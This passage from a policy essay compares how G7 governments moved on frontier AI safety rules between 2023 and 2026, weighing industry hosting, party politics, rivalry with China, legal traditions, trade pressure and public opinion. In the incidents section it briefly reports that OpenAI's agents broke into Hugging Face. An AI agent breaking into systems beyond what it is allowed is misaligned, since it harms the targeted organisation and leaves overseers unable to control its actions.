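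The rest of the record fits this explanation less well. American companies were already well ahead in October 2023, when Biden ordered them to report on their most powerful models. Britain buys most of its frontier models from abroad, yet it refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. California fits worst. It passed the first American law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, even though companies there received $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, about three quarters of the American total and eleven times as much as the other five G7 members in the table combined. It could perhaps do this because the law is fairly mild and companies cannot easily move away from the engineers and investors they depend on. Hosting the industry gives a government a reason to resist rules, but other reasons can outweigh it.

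### Why a host refuses a rule that a buyer accepts

To illustrate the conflict of interest, suppose one state, the host, has all the frontier developers, and another, the buyer, only buys their models. They are negotiating a rule requiring independent experts to test every new model before release, which takes effect only if both sign. The numbers are illustrative.

Testing gives each state a benefit of 3 units by preventing accidents. The host loses 5 units because its developers have to wait to sell their models, and the buyer loses 1 unit because its hospitals and banks get the models later. The host's result is 3 − 5 = −2 and the buyer's is 3 − 1 = +2. The table lists the host's result first.

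| | Buyer signs | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Host signs** | −2, +2 | 0, 0 |
| **Host refuses** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The host refuses to sign because signing never leaves it better off. The buyer cannot profitably pay the host to sign, because the buyer would gain only as much as the host would lose.

Now suppose that criminals could use an untested model to attack power grids in both countries, with a loss of 20 units in each. Testing lowers the chance of such an attack from 30% to 10%, so the expected saving for each state is

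(0.30 − 0.10) × 20 = 4 units

If both sign, the host gets 3 + 4 − 5 = +2 and the buyer gets 3 + 4 − 1 = +6. Both now prefer the rule, although neither cares more about the other than before. With these numbers, the host signs if testing lowers the chance of an attack by more than 10 percentage points.

A shared danger does not guarantee a common rule, because the host may be able to protect itself alone. If it could prevent the same attacks by letting only its own organisations use the model, and lost 1 unit in foreign sales, it would get 4 − 1 = +3, more than the +2 from the common rule. The buyer would be safer from attacks but would have to do without the model. The buyer might still persuade the host to accept the common rule by offering something else worth more than 1 unit, such as a large order for the host's chips. The American order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreigners from two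 Anthropic models, resembled the host's option of protecting itself alone.

The example treats each country as having a single interest, which poorly describes the United States, where California and the White House wanted different things.

### A change of president

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the United States changed presidents but kept the same companies, data centres and courts. Over that period it revoked its requirement that frontier developers report on their models and refused to sign the Paris statement. No other G7 member offers as clean a comparison of AI policy before and after a change of leader. The Republican Party had promised the revocation in its July 2024 platform, so the events of January 2025 are not needed to explain it.

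Party is a much worse guide in the other countries:

- In Britain, a Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but refused to sign in Paris in 2025, then signed the Paris Call in November 2026.
- Canada had Liberal governments throughout. They introduced an AI bill, let it lapse, turned to adoption in 2025 and signed both safety declarations in 2026.
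- Germany opposed binding duties for large models under a Social Democratic chancellor in 2023. A conservative one signed the call for mandatory testing in September 2026.
- Emmanuel Macron was president of France for the whole period, while French policy moved from resisting the AI Act's rules on models to leading a declaration on AI safety.

American voters are not sharply divided by party on AI either. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, calls the lack of polarisation "particularly striking" because Americans disagree along party lines about almost everything else. The Senate also did not split by party when it rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025.

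Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI does change with the president. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, based on a February 2026 survey, describes the Democrats' greater scepticism as a reversal. People probably trust a government more when they voted for it.

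So Trump's administration explains the American change better than a general difference between left and right does. This explanation still needs qualifying, because the administration removed most federal controls on frontier models in 2025 but then restricted the models in June 2026.

### Rivalry with China

Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks it would help China. A government that reasons this way should resist rules most when its lead is small, and be more willing to accept rules that also bind China. The American proposal to China for an incident notification system fits the second prediction, since both countries would take part. The other G7 members have no lead to lose, so the argument should matter less to them.

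The size of the American lead over China depends on the measure. In March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. DeepSeek's R1 had briefly drawn level in February 2025. The gap in resources is far larger. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Stanford HAI's private investment figures make China look weaker than it is because they exclude state money. Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

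An American official can argue that China is close behind, so the United States must not delay, or that China lacks the chips to overtake the United States during a few weeks of testing. The second argument seems stronger for short delays, as long as the United States keeps its advantage in chips.

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that, in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, clear majorities in 11 countries believed China was ahead of the United States in AI. But most Americans do not share Trump's conclusion that speed should come first. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters wanted a careful approach to developing AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

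The dates also suggest that rivalry with China was not the main cause of the reversal in 2025. Biden restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions in October 2023, the same month he imposed the reporting duty on American developers. He evidently thought the United States could compete with China and regulate its own companies at the same time. Both countries then signed the Bletchley Declaration. DeepSeek's release of R1 on the day Trump took office gave the new administration another argument for a decision Republicans had already made. Rivalry better explains the form of the restrictions in June 2026, when officials tried to keep foreigners from using the models.

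### Different legal traditions

Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products by setting broad safety requirements in law, leaving the technical details to standards bodies, and requiring the maker to show that a product complies before selling it. This is why toys and machines carry the CE mark. The AI Act applies the same method to high-risk AI. American law relies more on separate regulators for each sector, such as medicine or finance, and on lawsuits after something goes wrong. The political scientist Robert A. Kagan called the American style "adversarial legalism" in a 2001 book of that name.

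Two decisions about liability fit these traditions well. The European Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive but kept its rules for products. The Trump administration refused to protect AI companies from lawsuits, although it also rejected mandatory licensing.

But traditions change slowly, and the American position changed within weeks. The United States also has a long tradition of checking dangerous products in advance. Drug companies have had to show since 1938 that new medicines are safe before selling them, and new aircraft designs need federal certification. A licence for frontier models, as Senator Schiff has proposed, would be new for software, but drug companies already work under a similar rule. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that the United States often had stricter health and environmental rules than Europe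 until about 1990, when this began to reverse. If he is right, Europe's greater strictness is recent rather than a long tradition.

The other members do not fit the pattern well either. Britain and most of Canada share the common-law tradition with the United States, but Canada proposed a general AI law in 2022, and both Britain and Canada signed the Paris Call. Japan based much of its civil law on German and French models, but its AI law has no fines. Legal tradition therefore better explains what kind of rules a country writes than whether its government wants any.

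### Trade pressure on Europe

The EU depends on the United States for export sales, defence and advanced chips, so Washington can threaten to retaliate against European regulation. On 21 February 2025, ten days after the Paris summit, Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations on American technology companies. The White House singled out the EU's Digital Services Act and its Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat competitors.

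Such pressure can work. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Although this was a tax rather than a safety rule, it shows that a G7 government would give up a digital policy to protect its exports.

The EU held out longer. The United States had "pressed aggressively" for changes to both digital laws, according to PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025). Brussels Signal (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the dispute helped delay the trade statement the two sides published on 21 August. American negotiators wanted to treat the laws as trade barriers, while EU officials wanted to keep them out of the talks.

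The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) contains several passages that matter for AI:

| Subject | What the two sides agreed |
|---|---|
| Digital rules | To address "unjustified digital trade barriers" |
| Network usage fees, which online services would pay to telecoms companies | The EU will not adopt them |
| AI chips | The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion worth from the United States |
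| Technology security | The EU plans to adopt requirements "in line with those of the United States" |
| AI Act, Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act | No mention |

The omission of the AI Act is significant because the statement names other European laws that Americans disliked. The EU promised more flexibility on its carbon border charge and on two laws about companies' social and environmental duties, and promised to address American concerns about its deforestation law. On digital laws, the Americans got only the word "unjustified", which each side could interpret as it wished. The German Marshall Fund (2025), a think tank on transatlantic relations, also points out that the framework is not legally binding.

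The passage on chips may matter more in the long run. Washington promised to "endeavour to facilitate" chip exports once the EU had adopted suitable security requirements. If European data centres depend on those chips, the United States can put pressure on the EU by withholding them, without needing a tariff.

Europe's own campaign for lighter rules began before the pressure did. France, Germany and Italy were arguing for them in November 2023, Mario Draghi delivered his report on competitiveness in September 2024, and the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive ten days before Trump signed the memorandum. The digital omnibus is harder to classify because the Commission proposed it in November 2025, three months after the trade statement.

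The content of the omnibus is a better test than its date. If the Commission had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, it would probably have eased the duties for frontier models, which would have helped the large American developers. It left those duties as they were and postponed the rules for high-risk uses. American companies that sell hiring or medical software also benefited, but Germany had requested the special treatment for machinery. Washington was still dissatisfied five days after the Commission published the proposal, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers in Brussels that lower steel tariffs would depend on changes to their digital rules. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act.

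American pressure may have made some European governments more willing to support the delay. Fear of tariffs could also make officials enforce rules more gently, which outsiders would find hard to detect. But the pressure came too late to explain why Europe turned towards competitiveness.

### New capabilities and incidents

Governments may simply be responding to events. If so, they should all become more worried at about the same time, and mainly about the kind of harm they have just seen. The 2026 record roughly fits this pattern. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the G7 ministers' May declaration and Trump's June order both put hacking first. Loss of control returned to a G7 document in October, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Coxon warned about extinction.

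The public reacted as well. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of such warnings in September.

DeepSeek's R1, an earlier surprise, made governments in early 2025 more anxious about falling behind. The governments' statement at the Paris summit left out loss of control, even though the International AI Safety Report had come out shortly before. Governments may have reacted differently to Mythos because it could help an attacker, whereas R1 seemed to help a competitor. The report may have had less effect than the break-in at Hugging Face because it described dangers that might still come, while the break-in had already happened.

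Incidents also cannot explain why governments that followed the same news chose different remedies. In the autumn of 2026, Canada and Germany called for mandatory testing, a British minister rejected a national law on it, and the United States proposed a warning system to China. Incidents best explain the timing of the return to safety, but each government's earlier interests still influenced what it did.

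The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was an American decision, and Bitter argues that it accelerated a consensus among the other members that dependence on the United States is a liability. A government might have joined the later appeals for international cooperation because it feared AI, because it wanted a say in American decisions, or both.

### Do governments follow their publics?

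Public opinion explains the split poorly, because majorities in both Europe and the United States want regulation. In YouGov's *European Political Monthly*, a 2025 survey of seven EU countries including France, Germany and Italy, between 55% and 73% in each country said effective regulation was more important than encouraging development. In a 2026 Eurobarometer survey, described in The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*, 80% of people in the EU wanted careful regulation even if it constrained developers, while only 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible.

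American answers are similar. In May 2026 Fox News found that nearly eight in ten registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and most put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. 74% of voters in a Harris poll from the autumn wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic have often departed from public opinion on AI regulation. In December 2023 the campaign group ControlAI published a YouGov survey of Germany, France, Italy and Spain in *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023). More than 80% of respondents in each country thought the AI Act should hold the creators of models at least partly responsible. Three of the four governments had just tried to keep binding duties for those creators out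 of the law. ControlAI was campaigning for such duties, which may have influenced its choice of questions, but later surveys point in the same direction. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), from a Dutch research programme, found citizens in six countries "far less enthusiastic" about deregulation than their governments.

Politicians can ignore these majorities for several reasons. It is easy to tell an interviewer that AI should be safe, and few people are asked what they would give up for it. Someone who supports careful regulation may still be annoyed when a new model arrives in Germany three months late. Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI, as Balara notes.

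People do not necessarily want the rules that experts on frontier models have in mind. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, analysed a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from around 60% in Italy to more than 80% in Britain. But support for strict rules on AI at work fell sharply when respondents were given a scenario in which AI also created new jobs. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, analysed a 37-country survey and found that people in many countries were pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and inequality. A government could respond to these worries with retraining or labour law, without testing models for dangerous capabilities.

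Public opinion does not predict AI policy well in Britain or Italy. British support for an independent authority was the highest of the 11 countries, yet Britain had no law on frontier models at the end of 2026. Italian support was among the lowest, and Pew Research Center found that about four in ten Italians trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with about seven in ten Germans. The Italian government still passed a national AI law with prison sentences for harmful deepfakes, although such opinions might make signing appeals for AI safety less attractive to it.

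### Is the split transatlantic?

People who call the split "transatlantic" usually mean a dispute between the United States and the EU. The best argument for the term is that these two have the most different laws and have quarrelled about them most openly. The EU can fine a frontier developer or restrict its model, while no US federal statute puts safety duties on developers. At the Paris summit in 2025, Vance attacked European regulation, and the United States refused a statement that France, Germany, Italy and the EU all accepted. Trump then linked European regulation to trade.

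Two works from 2023 support the view that the gap between the American and European approaches predates Trump's return to office. *Digital Empires*, by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, contrasts an American model based on markets with a European one based on rights. *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, by Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, finds agreement on many principles but growing differences in the actual rules.

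One argument against the term is that the other G7 members do not fit it. Canada is on the American side of the Atlantic but was the only member to sign both declarations in the autumn of 2026. It had also changed its emphasis twice, from regulation to adoption in 2025 and partly back in 2026. Britain is in Europe but joined the United States in refusing the Paris statement. Japan is not on the Atlantic and has usually taken a middle position. It began the Hiroshima process but avoided imposing fines at home, and it signed only the second of the two declarations.

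Europe and the United States are also divided internally. Three EU countries resisted binding rules for large models in 2023, when the White House was introducing its own. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers despite the Trump administration's opposition.

Public attitudes do not split between the United States and Europe either. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons think AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Britons are closer to Americans than to other Europeans on this question. Pew Research Center found that 44% of Americans trust their own country to regulate AI and almost as many, 43%, trust the EU to do so.

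Some experts doubt that there is a general transatlantic divide over risk. In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, and colleagues compared American and European rules for many dangers. They found little overall difference in strictness, because each side was more cautious than the other about some risks. Other analysts think the divide between the US and China matters more. A Brookings briefing from July 2026 is titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

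Bitter's account suggests a third description, with the United States on one side and the other G7 members, including Canada and Japan, on the other. This fits access to frontier models well, because the other members are all potential customers who could be cut off. It fits safety declarations less well, because the other members often disagreed with each other about them.

Calling the G7's disagreement over AI safety "transatlantic" is misleading because it suggests two stable blocs. The term fairly describes the dispute over whether American companies should have to follow EU digital law. In the AI safety disagreement, the only consistent feature since January 2025 has been the US federal government's opposition to international rules that would limit its companies or its own decisions. Other members have sometimes joined it for their own reasons.

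### What so few cases cannot settle

Three of the G7's seven member countries share the EU AI Act, and another hosts most of the frontier developers. With so few independent cases, several explanations lead to the same predictions.

Of the possible explanations, hosting the industry and rivalry with China are the hardest to separate. The United States is the only member with many frontier developers, and therefore the only one with a lead over China to protect. If it rejects a testing rule, it could be defending company profits, its strategic position or both. Comparing it with a member that had a leading developer but no ambition to outcompete China would help to separate the two explanations, but the G7 has no such member.

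The effects of Trump's presidency and of trade pressure on Europe are also hard to separate, because the same administration changed American AI policy and threatened the tariffs. Europe's earlier debate shows that neither was necessary for the turn to competitiveness, but it cannot show how much of the AI Act the EU would have postponed in 2026 if Kamala Harris had won the presidency.

Fears of dangerous models and of losing access to them arose within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026, so Canada's support for an international institution could be a response to either. The published declarations do not show which, though private records of its officials' discussions might.

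The new Congress may soon test these explanations again, since Democrats will control both houses while Trump remains president. If Congress passes binding rules for frontier developers and Trump signs them, then neither the industry's location nor his earlier opposition was enough to prevent them.
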